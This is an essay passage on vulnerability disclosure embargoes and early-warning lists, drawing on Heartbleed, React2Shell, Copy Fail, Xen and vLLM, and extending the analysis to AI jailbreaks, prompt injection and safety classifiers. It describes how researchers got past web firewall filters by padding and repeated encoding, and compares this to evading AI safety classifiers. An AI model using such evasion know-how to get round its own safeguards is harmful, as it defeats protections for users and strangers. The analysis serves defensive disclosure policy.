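The classic measurements of patching come from Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. It became public on 7 April 2014, and Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the web repeatedly over the following weeks. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at the start. Within 48 hours the 500 most visited sites had all patched the bug, but about 11% of encrypted sites among the top million had not. Patching nearly stopped after the first couple of weeks, and about 3% were still vulnerable two months later. The team found no sign of attacks before publication and recorded the first attempts within a day of it.

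Large sites thus needed about two days, and only a few of them had received a private head start. A T much above three would be hard to justify for companies like these. The many smaller sites are the larger worry, and no list would have included them.

Three weeks after publication, the researchers found contact details for the operators of roughly 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They emailed half of the operators immediately and the rest later. Over the next eight days, 39.5% of the notified group patched their machines, against 26.8% of the group not yet emailed. Direct messages therefore raised patching by nearly half, although most recipients still did not patch in that time. These operators had already missed or ignored three weeks of headlines, and a notice sent on the first day might have reached more willing readers. The emails contained nothing secret. A developer can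 likewise email every deployer it knows of on the day it publishes, and get much of the benefit of direct contact without risking a leak.

Heartbleed also shows that different people can find the same flaw independently. The bug had been in the code for two years when researchers at Google and at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it separately, before it became public. Both teams reported it, which an attacker would not have done.

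### What the economists found

The formula treats the date of the fix, attackers' effort and list members' honesty as given. Economists who studied software disclosure in the 2000s let some of these depend on the disclosure rules, and their results make long private periods look worse than the formula does.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, consider a public body such as CERT/CC that grants the vendor a protected period before it publishes a flaw. The vendor decides when to release a patch, but it bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so left alone it takes longer than is best for society. The public body does better by shortening the period so that the vendor patches sooner. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. Work-arounds, which some users can apply without a patch, let the public body publish sooner,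 but total harm can still rise because users who can protect themselves gain at the expense of those who cannot. An advisory that offers only a mitigation creates a similar divide between a large deployer and a small app maker.

Arora and Telang later tested the central assumption with two colleagues. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) uses records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus, and finds that vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public. An embargo therefore removes some of the pressure on vendors to fix the flaw.

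The developer may not control when a flaw becomes public. In Nizovtsev and Thursby's *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, software users who only want to reduce their own losses can rationally publish a flaw on an open forum, and under some conditions this leaves everyone better off. A deployer left off the private warning list that finds the flaw itself is in much the same position, and it has not agreed to keep the flaw secret.

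Selling early warnings creates a different problem. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares two kinds of go-between. A public body like CERT pays researchers nothing and warns everybody for free, while a firm like iDefense buys flaws from researchers and warns only its paying subscribers. In the paper's model, a researcher and a hacker race to find a single flaw. Each may find it by chance, and working harder improves the odds. If the hacker finds it first, he attacks everyone, and if the researcher does, the go-between warns its audience.

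In the paper's model, the firm chooses the subscription fee that earns it the most, and that fee attracts exactly the third of users with the most to lose. Because losses rise steeply from one user to the next, this group would suffer about 70% of the damage if everyone were attacked. A private warning to subscribers can therefore cover most of the harm while leaving two thirds of users without protection.

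The firm also has a reason to leak. Suppose the researcher and the hacker each have a 20% chance of finding the flaw. The researcher finds it first, or alone, 18% of the time, and the hacker later finds it too in only 2% of all cases. If the firm keeps the flaw secret, a subscription prevents an attack only in that 2%. If the firm lets the flaw become public once its subscribers are safe, non-subscribers are attacked in the full 18%, so the firm can charge more for protection. Kannan and Telang conclude that an unregulated firm of this kind almost always leaves users worse off than the free public service, even when researchers report nothing to the public body voluntarily.

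Forbidding leaks helps, but the firm then does better than the public service only if few researchers would have reported flaws for free. The best arrangement in the model is a public body that pays researchers and tells everyone. Payment also makes the researcher work harder, so the hacker is less likely to find a flaw first and puts in less effort.

The paper makes the strong assumptions that one firm has a monopoly, attacks happen instantly, and users' losses follow a particular formula. More importantly for this comparison, it assumes that everyone who gets the free public warning is protected at once. Heartbleed showed that this can be far from true, and a realistic delay in protection would strengthen the case for an early warning for at least some users.

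The firms of the time also behaved better than the theory predicted. According to Krebs on Security (2010), iDefense and its competitor, the Zero-Day Initiative, sent their customers stopgap protection and otherwise said nothing until the vendor had released its update. Immunity, which sold attack tools for testing defences, however, reported flaws only to vendors that were its customers.

But keeping flaws private could also do harm. NSS Labs' *The Known Unknowns* (2013) found that flaws known to such privileged groups between 2010 and 2012 stayed private for an average of 151 days before a patch appeared. With the example value of b, an embargo of that length adds about 3.0 in harm from rediscovery, more than the 2.1 it prevents, even if nobody leaks.

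The vendor may contribute to the delay. *An examination of private intermediaries' roles in software vulnerabilities disclosure* (Li and Rao, 2007) finds that private warning services do not change the best time for a public body to publish, but they do lead vendors to take longer to produce a patch when a leak is unlikely. Records of 1,493 flaws from CERT/CC and 326 from iDefense support this. In the formula, a trustworthy list lowers P but may lengthen d. An embargo that ends on a fixed date, whether or not the vendor is ready, would remove most of the temptation to delay.

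### Where the software assumptions fail for AI models

All of this research describes flaws that a patch removes and that harm users who haven't installed it. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often don't fit that description.

When a developer blocks a jailbreak of a hosted model, deployers have nothing to install, so T and the benefit of warning them are both close to zero.

The victims also differ, because someone who jailbreaks a model to write attack software harms strangers who may never have used it. An attacker blocked by one deployer can switch to another that offers the same model, so the harm may hardly fall until nearly every deployer has closed the gap. The formula assumes that protecting 70% of users prevents 70% of the harm, but warning even a long list of deployers might achieve very little.

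Publication can also lead to harm faster, because a jailbreak or injection text may itself be an exploit that attackers can copy. VulnCheck's median of 80 days does not apply in that case, and harm could reach its full rate within hours. This strengthens the case for a private warning whenever deployers can act on it.

Rediscovery may also be faster, because anyone with an account can try prompts on a public chatbot. In the race that Kannan and Telang describe, there is only one flaw to find, so a hacker who expects to come second tries less hard. But a hacker looking for jailbreaks can look for a different one.

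Pressure on the developer also has less predictable effects. Arora and colleagues assume that a vendor can deliver a patch sooner if it has to. A developer in a hurry may instead tighten its classifier so much that it blocks more harmless requests. If nobody knows how to remove the weakness, T has no end and the formula no longer applies.

An early warning to deployers looks most useful for prompt injection. Suppose deployers need a day to stop their email assistants from sending messages. If the deployers on the list serve 70% of users, the warning avoids harm of 0.7. If the flaw is as easy to find as in the last row of the table, with b at 0.3, a list of 20 members adds harm of 0.35 for each day of embargo. A one-day embargo therefore reduces total harm, a two-day embargo adds about as much harm as it avoids, and a week-long embargo adds more than three times as much as it avoids.

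## Two recent software flaws, one with an early warning and one without

In December 2025 the maintainers of React, a popular library for building websites, warned hosting and firewall companies of a critical flaw about two days before publishing it. In April 2026 a security firm published a serious flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, when Linux distributors had received no notice. These cases give some idea of how quickly deployers can act when warned, which the model in the previous section had to assume, and of what happens to those who aren't warned.

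### React2Shell

React runs mainly in the visitor's browser, but a newer feature called React Server Components moves some of the work to the website's server, which has to decode data that browsers send it. The decoding code did not check this data properly, so an attacker could make the server run any program by sending a single web request, without logging in. The flaw also affected Next.js, a framework from the hosting company Vercel that includes a copy of React. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-55182, received the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and its finders named it React2Shell.

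On 29 November, Lachlan Davidson, a researcher in New Zealand, reported the flaw to Meta, where React began. Meta confirmed it the next day, and the React team had a fix on 1 December. The team then began working with hosting providers and open-source projects to check the fix and set up mitigations (React, 2025, *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*).

Vercel did much of the contacting. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* lists AWS, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Netlify, Fastly and Deno among the companies it brought in. Vercel had no standing list of contacts, so its executive Talha Tariq relied on personal relationships with security chiefs at the large companies, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. He thinks the industry needs a more sustainable method. According to Shortridge in *Fastly's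 Proactive Protection for React2Shell*, Fastly heard on the evening of 1 December and then put other companies in touch with Vercel, so the group was still growing two days before publication.

Most of these companies responded with filters on a web application firewall, a service that inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. The provider can add a filter without changing its customers' code. Cloudflare (2025) switched on its filters for both free and paying customers at 17:00 GMT on 2 December, about 22 hours before the advisory was due. It saw no attempt to use the flaw before publication, which suggests that the warning had not leaked to attackers. AWS added filters to its firewall, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025). Fastly's customers had to switch on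 their filter themselves.

The React team published the fix and the advisory on 3 December. It told site owners to update immediately and not to rely on the providers' mitigations. Still, a small shop on Cloudflare's free plan had some protection before its owner could have heard of the flaw.

### How far the filters held

Davidson and a friend, Sylvie Mayer, had a working exploit on the first day. They had developed it together and signed a paper agreement not to share it. They used the embargo to look for companies that pay bounties for reports of serious flaws. Mayer scanned about four million domains and found that roughly 2% ran Next.js, though many of those ran versions too old to contain the flaw.

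When the advisory came out, they tried the exploit on the companies they had picked. According to Mayer's diary on sylvie.fyi, they got into a couple at once, but Cloudflare's filter blocked them elsewhere, and they soon ran out of targets that were not behind Cloudflare or Vercel. They spent about ten hours looking for another form of the attack, with little success. Mayer then remembered that many firewalls stop reading a request after a certain length, and she got past Cloudflare by padding the request. By then the filter had held for most of a day against the two people best equipped to beat it. They reported the bypass to Cloudflare the same night.

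Other attackers were further behind. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the advisory, and AWS gives the same timing. But many of the first exploits to circulate were fake, and Mayer found that some scanning tools wrongly reported to site owners that their sites were safe. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) estimates that a genuine exploit became public about 30 hours after the advisory. Fastly's filters recorded almost no suspicious requests until about an hour before that exploit appeared, but within two hours of its appearance they were recording 36,792 an hour.

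Mayer suspects that AWS shortened those 30 hours by publishing its firewall rules. Several people who worked alongside the exploit's author told her that the rules gave them a big clue. Firewall rules have to describe what they block, so anyone who can read them learns something about the attack.

Vercel staff had said that the platform itself had protection beyond its firewall, but on 4 December Mayer accidentally found a way past the firewall, and the exploit worked. The next day Vercel began offering $50,000 for each new way past its firewall. It paid $1 million for 20 techniques (Mayer counts 23) and updated its filter 20 times in the first 48 hours. It also added a second defence inside the running application, using an idea that Deno had tried first. This blocks the step that turns the attacker's text into a running program, however the attacker disguises the text. Vercel says its logs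 from this second layer show that the firewall was highly effective, but those logs don't cover the days before the layer existed, including the day Mayer got through.

Cloudflare caused an outage while improving its filter. Its firewall read only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, while Next.js accepts a megabyte by default. On 5 December engineers were raising the limit, probably because of Mayer's report, though *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) does not mention her. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off through a system that changes every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered an old bug in the firewall code. From 08:47 to 09:12 GMT, the sites of customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors, whether or not they used React. It would be unfair to blame the private warning, since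 Cloudflare was hurrying because of attacks that followed publication. A longer embargo might have let Cloudflare widen the filter more slowly, but it would also have given someone else more time to find the flaw.

Sites on other hosts, with no filter in front of them, were open to attack until their owners updated. By mid-December, researchers at Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 60 affected organisations, CyberScoop reports. The Stack, citing the security company Wiz, reports that attackers used the flaw to collect passwords and the keys to companies' cloud accounts. In April 2026, researchers at Cisco were still finding victims. VPN Central's *React2Shell attacks hit 766 Next.js hosts in 24 hours* reports their count from a single campaign. Nobody has published how many of the victims had a filter in front of them.

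The React team gave early warning again when researchers found two further, less serious flaws in the same code. It told hosting providers on 8 December and made the flaws public on 11 December, according to *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* by React (2025).

### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. It lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine. An attacker needs some other way in first, so it is less dangerous than React2Shell for a typical website. But it is very dangerous on machines that strangers share, such as hosting servers and machines that test outsiders' code.

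The security company Theori found the flaw after one of its researchers suspected a particular kind of mistake and the company's AI tool, Xint Code, searched the kernel's cryptography code for it in about an hour. Xint (2026), the part of Theori that makes the tool, reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March. The developers added a fix to the main public version of the kernel on 1 April. Theori published the flaw with a working exploit on 29 April, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May.

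Theori seems to have believed that the distributors were ready. Xint wrote that it had held the exploit back for a month "while distros prepared patches" and that the major patches were out. Theori likewise said that vendors were distributing emergency updates. But no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel when the advisory came out, according to *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. Ubuntu 20.04 to 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023 and SUSE Linux Enterprise had no fix on 30 April, and CERT-EU could not establish Red Hat's position.

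Press reports differ from this. CyberScoop's *'Copy Fail' is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reports that the major distributions issued patches before publication, and Bonifield (2026), in *Severe Linux Copy Fail security flaw uncovered using AI scanning help*, names Arch and Fedora as having patches or mitigations. CERT-EU's statement was probably too broad, but its list includes several systems that companies commonly run on servers, and those were exposed.

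These distributors had not shipped the fix, though it had been public for four weeks by then. Sam James, who works on the Gentoo distribution, put part of the blame on the kernel team. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, quotes Brian Pak of Theori, who said the company had given the team a fully working exploit and learned only later that such details do not automatically reach distributors. James argued that the team therefore knew how serious the flaw was but gave no sign of urgency in its public record of the flaw.

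In *CVE-2026-31431*, Solar Designer (2026), who runs the distributors' list at Openwall, counted 168 flaws that the kernel team had scored for severity on the same day as Copy Fail. Copy Fail scored 7.8 and the others between 7.1 and 9.8, so a distributor reading the scores had no reason to pick it out.

In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, part of the same discussion as James, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) explained that the security team's role ends once a fix enters the main version, and that it makes no announcements to anyone. He did not remember whether Theori's report had included an exploit, because the team had since handled hundreds, if not thousands, of reports. In another message he pointed to distributions that do not follow the kernel's stable releases.

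His criticism is fair to some distributions but not to others. Theori tested Amazon Linux with kernel 6.18.8, and the fix was in 6.18.22, so a newer release from the same series would have protected its users. But the Red Hat and SUSE kernels that Theori tested belonged to the 6.12 series, and Ubuntu's to 6.17. James (2026) pointed out in *CVE-2026-31431*, on the day of publication, that no series before 6.18 had the fix. Distributors on those series would have had to adapt it themselves, and they first needed to know that it mattered.

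Solar Designer thought the decision not to tell the distributors was partly the researchers', but he did not really blame them. Someone reporting a kernel flaw has to go to the kernel team first, wait for the fix and only then contact the distributors' list, and the two groups have very different rules. In March the security company Qualys had said it would stop using the list for this reason, though it said the list had clearly been useful because members reviewed and tested the patches thoroughly and prepared their updates in advance. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to notify the list itself, about a week before publication, when it knows that a flaw will attract attention.

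Administrators could protect themselves in the meantime by disabling the part of the kernel that contained the flaw. But the published instructions failed on some enterprise kernels, where that part is built in and cannot be unloaded. With a week's notice, distributors might have discovered this and offered an alternative before the exploit was public.

### What the comparison can show

| | React2Shell | Copy Fail |
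|---|---|---|
| From report to fix | 2 days | 9 days |
| From report to publication | 4 days | 37 days |
| Private warning to providers or distributors | About 2 days | None |
| Protected on day one | Sites behind a working filter, and sites that updated at once | Systems on the newest kernels, and Ubuntu 26.04, which did not have the flaw |
| Exposed on day one | Vulnerable sites with no filter that had not updated | Ubuntu 20.04 to 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, SUSE Linux Enterprise |
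| Working exploit public | About 30 hours after publication | At publication |

Copy Fail stayed out of the news nine times as long as React2Shell, but the extra time did little to help people running older kernels. Attackers could study the fix from 1 April, while distributors didn't know it deserved their attention. The React providers had much less time but knew what to prepare for. Cloudflare's filters were running less than a day after Fastly first heard of the flaw. If other large providers are as quick, the three days assumed in the model for a warned deployer may be more than needed, at least when a filter is enough.

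However, the flaws are too different for the comparison to isolate the effect of the warning. A React attack arrives as a web request, so a company between the attacker and the site can block it. Someone using Copy Fail already has an account on the machine, so there is no firewall in between to block the attack. A site owner can install a new version of React fairly quickly, but a distributor has to adapt and test a kernel fix for each version it supports, and its users usually have to restart their machines. Davidson also kept his exploit private until someone else had published one, while Theori released its exploit with the advisory. If Davidson had done the same, attackers would have begun probing the filters in earnest a day earlier.

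It is also unknown what would have happened to React sites without the early warning. Cloudflare counted 582 million filter hits between 3 and 11 December, but that figure overstates the number of break-ins prevented, because security firms' scanning tools were among the most frequent sources. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by The Stack, called the alarm an overreaction because few organisations used the affected feature. Microsoft saw React applications on tens of thousands of devices in several thousand organisations, although not all were vulnerable.

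The closest thing to a controlled test came on 3 December, when Davidson and Mayer ran the same exploit against sites with and without filters. The results support the providers' claim that the early warning protected people. But Davidson and Mayer tried only companies that pay bounties, and they were looking for money rather than conducting an experiment.

The harm from Copy Fail is even harder to estimate. CISA's listing means it had evidence of attacks, but Borecraft (2026) notes that Microsoft had seen only preliminary testing of exploits by early May. CyberScoop found that researchers did not yet know how many organisations had been harmed. Solar Designer's request for a week's notice is therefore supported more by Qualys's good experience with the list than by measured damage.

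### Firewall filters and safety classifiers

A firewall filter works much like a safety classifier. Both try to block harmful requests and let the rest through, and both leave the underlying flaw in place. The operator can update either one centrally, without customers having to do anything. Attackers also disguise their requests in similar ways. Davidson and Mayer got past Vercel's filter by encoding their text several times so that the filter didn't recognize it, and Vercel responded by making the filter decode each request until nothing was left to decode. Filters can also stop attacks that were unknown when the filters were written. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that rules written for earlier React flaws already covered at least some of those disclosed in May 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope for similar protection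 against new jailbreaks.

But the React filters had a much easier target. Vercel says nobody has found a way to exploit the flaw without access to one particular JavaScript feature. Vercel could block that access entirely because no legitimate application in its trials needed it. Requests for harmful help have no such common element. People can phrase them in countless ways, and a defender may use the same words as an attacker. As a result, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests, whereas Vercel reported no such problem with its second layer.

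A firewall filter also has to work only until the site owner updates the software. Vercel and Cloudflare both told their customers that filters were no substitute for updating. A developer that uses a classifier to block 20 jailbreaks in two days may have no update to offer, so the 21st jailbreak will be tried on the same model. The classifier then has to work indefinitely, and deployers may never be able to stop worrying about it.

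Site owners and AI deployers also have different interests in their filters. A site owner wants the firewall to catch every attack because the owner is the victim. A safety classifier restricts the deployer's own users, usually to protect strangers, and the deployer may want it loosened if users complain about blocked requests.

Prompt injection is closer to React2Shell, since the deployer and its users are the ones harmed. If a pattern of planted text reliably takes over a model, a cloud platform that learns of it privately could filter it out for all its customers, including small ones that no developer would have warned, as Cloudflare did for React2Shell. The platform would still need a second line of defence, such as limiting which tools the model can use, because a model has no single function that the platform could safely block.

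The filter would also need to be kept confidential. AWS's published rules gave only hints about the React exploit, and skilled people had to work out the rest. A filter for planted text might contain the text itself, or something close to it, so anyone who received the filter would have most of the attack.

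## Choosing who is warned first

Vercel's executive warned the security chiefs he already knew. The choice was just as informal with Heartbleed in 2014. According to Durumeric and colleagues' timeline, Google patched its own servers on 21 March, the day one of its researchers found the bug. Cloudflare learned of it on 31 March, a day before Google told the OpenSSL developers who had to fix it. Akamai, which also delivers websites for their owners, learned on 4 April, and several Linux distributions on 6 April, the day before publication. Yahoo and other well-known sites were still vulnerable on 8 April.

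Cloudflare and Akamai were sensible choices, since each could protect many sites at once. But Yahoo also had many users, and it couldn't apply for a warning because there was no list to join. Projects with a standing list have to decide in advance who qualifies for a warning, and their criteria vary widely.

### The Linux distributions' nine criteria

Solar Designer wrote down the criteria for joining the Linux distributors' list in a June 2017 message, which Dowideit (2017) quoted in full in a reply, *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*. The criteria have hardly changed since. Openwall gives reasons for several of them, and the purpose of the others is fairly clear.

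| The distribution should | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Be an actively maintained Unix-like system with substantial open-source content | Members share much of the same code, so one warning is useful to many of them |
| Have users beyond its own organisation | A warning protects outsiders as well as the member |
| Have at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws, within 10 days of publication | A slow distributor's users gain little from an extra week |
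| Not be merely a rebuild of another distribution | A rebuild usually has to wait for the original's fix anyway |
| Take part in the relevant public communities | A distributor that ignores public warnings has no use for private ones |
| Accept the list's policy | Members are bound to secrecy |
| Contribute to the list's work | Reports get checked, and the administrator doesn't do everything |
| Be able to handle encrypted email | Outsiders cannot read warnings on the way |
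| Have someone vouch for at least one of its people | The list has some assurance about who will hold the secrets |

None of these criteria sets a minimum size. The second excludes a company that maintains its own version of Linux only for its own servers, however many servers it has. A small volunteer distribution can qualify if outsiders use it and it fixes flaws promptly.

The 10-day rule is the easiest to check because the dates of past fixes are public. Some of those fixes must be for flaws the list handled, to show that membership would have been relevant to the applicant. Openwall prefers fixes to come much sooner than 10 days, since the head start is often only about seven days.

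The rule on contributions came from Solar Designer's experience of running the list. He set out 18 jobs for members, five technical and 13 administrative. They include testing proposed fixes, looking for the same mistake in other programs and checking whether a flaw has already become public. Until then, he wrote, all members had shared responsibility for most of this work, so no one in particular was responsible for it and he often ended up doing it himself. He wanted to assign each job to particular distributions so that he could ask them to explain when something went wrong and see which members were still paying attention.

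Vouching is the criterion most open to favouritism. The voucher must already be on the private list, or have been active for years on the public one without any tie to the applicant. A competent distributor with no friends in that community could struggle to find a voucher. Public applications partly guard against favouritism, because members and outsiders can read each request and challenge it on the public list.

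### Xen and the case for telling everyone at once

Xen's first policy, *Security vulnerability process* (2011), opened its early-warning list to large hosting companies, large organisations that used Xen themselves, and makers of widely deployed systems. As a rule of thumb, "large" meant at least 300,000 guests (virtual machines running on Xen). Xen would consider other well-established organisations case by case if they had a mature process for handling security problems.

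The first serious test came in 2012 with a flaw called XSA-7. Jackson (2012), in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, reported on behalf of the security team that a public cloud provider had asked to join the list but was kept out because it appeared to be too small. Meanwhile, a company already on the list lobbied for a delay until the flaw's discoverer asked for one. Publication slipped from 1 May to 12 June, which left the excluded provider uninformed for longer.

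In the discussion that followed, Campbell (2012), who had previously supported the list, argued for abolishing it. He accepted that early warnings might suit Linux distributions, which prepare an update and release it on the agreed day. But many of Xen's direct users are hosting companies, which can install the fix on their own servers without publishing anything and so are safe before their competitors have heard of the flaw. Campbell wanted Xen to tell only those needed to write and test the fix, and then publish it to everybody. He thought this was the only properly fair way because "everyone starts out on the same footing". He argued that any list would bring disputes over membership and competition, and would still be unfair unless everyone could join.

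Campbell also doubted that attackers would gain much. Those who already knew of the flaw would learn nothing, and the rest would have little reason to write an exploit for something administrators were busy fixing. This was too optimistic, at least for the flaws attackers care about most, as React2Shell later showed. But his objection to the unequal start does not depend on this prediction.

Others wanted to keep a list but change who was on it. George Dunlap of Citrix proposed admitting only software suppliers. He argued that there were few enough to include them all, and that they would want a short embargo for their customers' sake. He believed that most Xen installations belonged to organisations outside the list, and that members who could vote on the embargo would look after themselves. He also thought that favouring large incumbents might be illegal in many countries, though he cited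 no law or case. Jan Beulich of SUSE, a Linux company, agreed that suppliers should use the embargo to prepare and test fixes, and that doing more than that would give some companies an unfair advantage.

Matt Wilson of Amazon replied that the aim should be to reduce the days of risk after publication to zero for all users, including those who use Xen through a hosting company. Warning only software suppliers could not do that, because an update protects nobody until it is installed. Amazon had an obvious interest in this argument, but it's a strong one. Making Amazon wait until publication to protect its servers would put smaller hosts on an equal footing with it, but would expose Amazon's customers for longer. Dunlap answered that the risk begins when vulnerable software goes into use, because an attacker may already have found the flaw. A brief embargo for suppliers might therefore protect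 more people overall than a longer one that gave hosts time to install the fix.

Xen then polled its community, and the best-supported option was to warn software suppliers and a wide set of users, according to Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update*. The committers, who approve changes to the code, unanimously adopted the new rules in 2013, according to Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*. Hosting companies and software suppliers of any size could apply, but organisations that used Xen only for themselves still needed 300,000 guests.

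Xen asked whether a service was genuine instead of how large it was. The Xen Project's *Security policy* still includes its rules of thumb for deciding this. A commercial service qualifies if people are paying for it. A free project will very likely qualify if two or three developers each work on it three or four hours a week, but probably won't if one person works on it a few hours a month.

### XSA-108 and the rush to join

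The broader rules were in force when a researcher found XSA-108 in 2014. The flaw let someone with administrator rights inside one guest crash the whole server or read up to three kilobytes of its memory, which might hold another customer's data. It affected only one of Xen's two main types of guest. Xen Project's *XSA-108*, an account published with the advisory on 1 October, gives these details.

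*How Xen Manages Security Disclosure* (Kerner, 2015) reports that Amazon, Rackspace and IBM's SoftLayer rebooted servers in their public clouds to install the fix. Customers needed to know that their virtual machines would restart, so cloud companies announced maintenance. Shellshock, another serious flaw, had become public shortly before, and journalists and bloggers began to guess what the reboots were for.

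The announcements also alerted other Xen hosts to an unpublished flaw that they would want to know about early. Xen's change history shows no additions to the list between June 2013 and 26 September 2014, and then 27 in six days. SoftLayer itself joined on 29 September, two days before publication. Alibaba joined the next day, along with a dozen others. Any hosting company on the list could have applied in the previous year, when the security team would have had time to examine the request. Instead, the team had to decide quickly which unfamiliar applicants to trust with details of the flaw.

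The week exposed four gaps in the rules. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* raised them with the community a few days later, and Xen approved new rules in February 2015.

| Dispute | During XSA-108 | Rule since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | The team searched applicants' websites for proof that they used Xen | Applicants write to a public mailing list with set evidence, and the team must refuse incomplete requests |
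| Sharing between members | The policy was unclear, and the team allowed it as it had in 2012 | Members' security teams may share fixes and analysis |
| Installing the fix early | Some members thought it forbidden, and others went ahead | The team normally permits it, and each advisory states any limits |
| Telling customers | Some hosts announced reboots before others asked whether they could | Members may disclose that an issue exists, its number and its publication date, and may say that a reboot is for security |

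The team had tended to accept applicants who seemed genuine. It mostly waived the requirement for a public security policy, because nobody could say what counted as one. It rejected three groups: those who used Xen only for experiments, those who made add-ons such as control panels without changing Xen itself, and consultants who helped others run their systems. It told the consultants that their clients might qualify. Admitting these groups would have spread the secret to more people without protecting many more users.

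Some applicants had no public address for reporting security problems. That made it hard to check whether the person writing represented the company. It also meant that a company could benefit from Xen's careful process while offering outsiders no way to report flaws in its own products. Applicants must now provide such an address.

Ian Jackson wanted to leave as little as possible to the team's judgement. One proposal in the Xen Project (2014) discussion would have forbidden the team to look for missing evidence, since helping some applicants with their paperwork would give them an advantage over the rest. Later that year, in *Security policy ambiguities*, Jackson (2014) objected to a system that depended on members doing routine work, because he thought nobody would care enough to do it and it would invite favouritism or its opposite. Dunlap wasn't convinced that simple rules could cover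 every case. Jackson answered that Xen's criteria were already objective in spirit and that only the form of the application had been too vague. His view largely prevailed, though the team still had to judge whether a service was genuine.

The argument over installing fixes early resumed where it had stopped in 2012. Deegan (2014), in *Security policy ambiguities*, recalled that the list had been created so that members could develop and test fixes. Large hosts joined because they ran modified versions of Xen and needed the same preparation time. Letting them also install fixes before publication gave them an advantage over non-members. Deegan still "reluctantly" agreed to early installation, because by then almost any hosting company could join the list, and fewer servers would be unprotected on publication day. He rejected the argument that such a large list was bound to leak, but wanted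 short embargoes.

Xen's final rule lets members install a fix early, even on servers where outsiders run their own virtual machines. The team will restrict this only if a patched server would behave in a visibly different way that could help someone rediscover the flaw (Xen Project, 2015). The Linux list is stricter, which makes some sense, since a distributor would have to send the fix to its customers, and attackers could then study it, while a hosting company can keep the fix on its own machines.

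Xen thought the process worked extremely well for XSA-108, but it gave no figures on attacks, and nobody can say what would have happened without the early warning. Still, the flaw apparently stayed secret for the last six days before disclosure, while 27 new members joined the list, which is some evidence that admitting small hosts is not reckless.

The list now has 75 entries, one of which is Xen's own security team. The list's history records only five removals, including Google in 2018 and Linode in 2019. SoftLayer still appears under its old name. A company that has stopped using Xen might keep receiving confidential warnings until someone notices, so a list probably needs members to renew their applications. The Linux list reduces this problem by expecting members to keep contributing work. It also subscribes named individuals, so that the administrator knows who can read a warning,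 while Xen requires a shared team address because people change jobs. In 2012 one company on Xen's list had only one person subscribed, and its security team seems to have learned of a flaw late.

### vLLM's list

vLLM runs AI models on a deployer's own machines, so its list is closer than Xen's to the subject here. In August 2025 Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced that the list was open "only to open source operating system distributors". A company that ran vLLM for thousands of customers but did not distribute an operating system was not eligible.

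The written rules have since become much broader. By April 2026, vLLM's *Security Policy* admitted organisations that either ship or use vLLM and meet at least one of three conditions:

- a substantial internal deployment of vLLM
- an established internal security team and comprehensive compliance measures
- active and consistent contributions to the project.

The maintainers still decide each case. They may give notice of flaws rated moderate or worse, usually a few days before release, and may drop an organisation that releases a fix or any information early.

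The first condition reverses the Linux rule on outside users. A bank that runs vLLM only for its own staff can join vLLM's list, but a bank that maintains its own Linux only for its staff cannot join the distributors' list. vLLM's rule is better for the bank, but it means that a place on the list may go to an organisation that protects nobody else. The second condition is looser still, because a large company could meet it while hardly using vLLM. None of the three conditions covers how quickly an applicant installs fixes or how many people outside the organisation depend on it.

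Applications go privately to a small team. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* names its four members, two of whom, Huzaifa Sidhpurwala and Russell Bryant, had Red Hat addresses when the list was announced. Red Hat distributes Linux, so it would qualify under both the original rule and the present one. There is no sign that they have favoured their employer, and someone has to review the applications. But a rejected competitor of Red Hat would have no public record to compare its case with. Xen's system of public requests and published decisions would provide such a record.

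### Paying for a place, or being invited

Some software maintainers sell early notice of security flaws. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a nonprofit that maintains BIND, a widely used program for looking up internet addresses, includes it in paid support. The fees help maintain software that everyone else uses for free, and a contract lets the maintainer hold a named customer to secrecy. Paying customers also have an obvious use for the software.

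A fee is a poor measure of how many people a warning would protect, because a free public service with many users may be unable to pay what a company with few users can easily afford. Kannan and Telang's warning about firms that profit from leaks applies less to ISC, which maintains the program and would damage itself by letting its users be harmed. But a seller of early notice still has some reason to keep the time before the public advisory long enough for the notice to be worth buying.

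Anthropic invited organisations to join Project Glasswing. When it announced the programme in April 2026, it named Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and said that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also have access. Members get to use a model that can find flaws in their own code. This is more than a warning about one flaw, but the reason for selecting them is the same, because many people depend on their software and they can fix it before others get similar tools.

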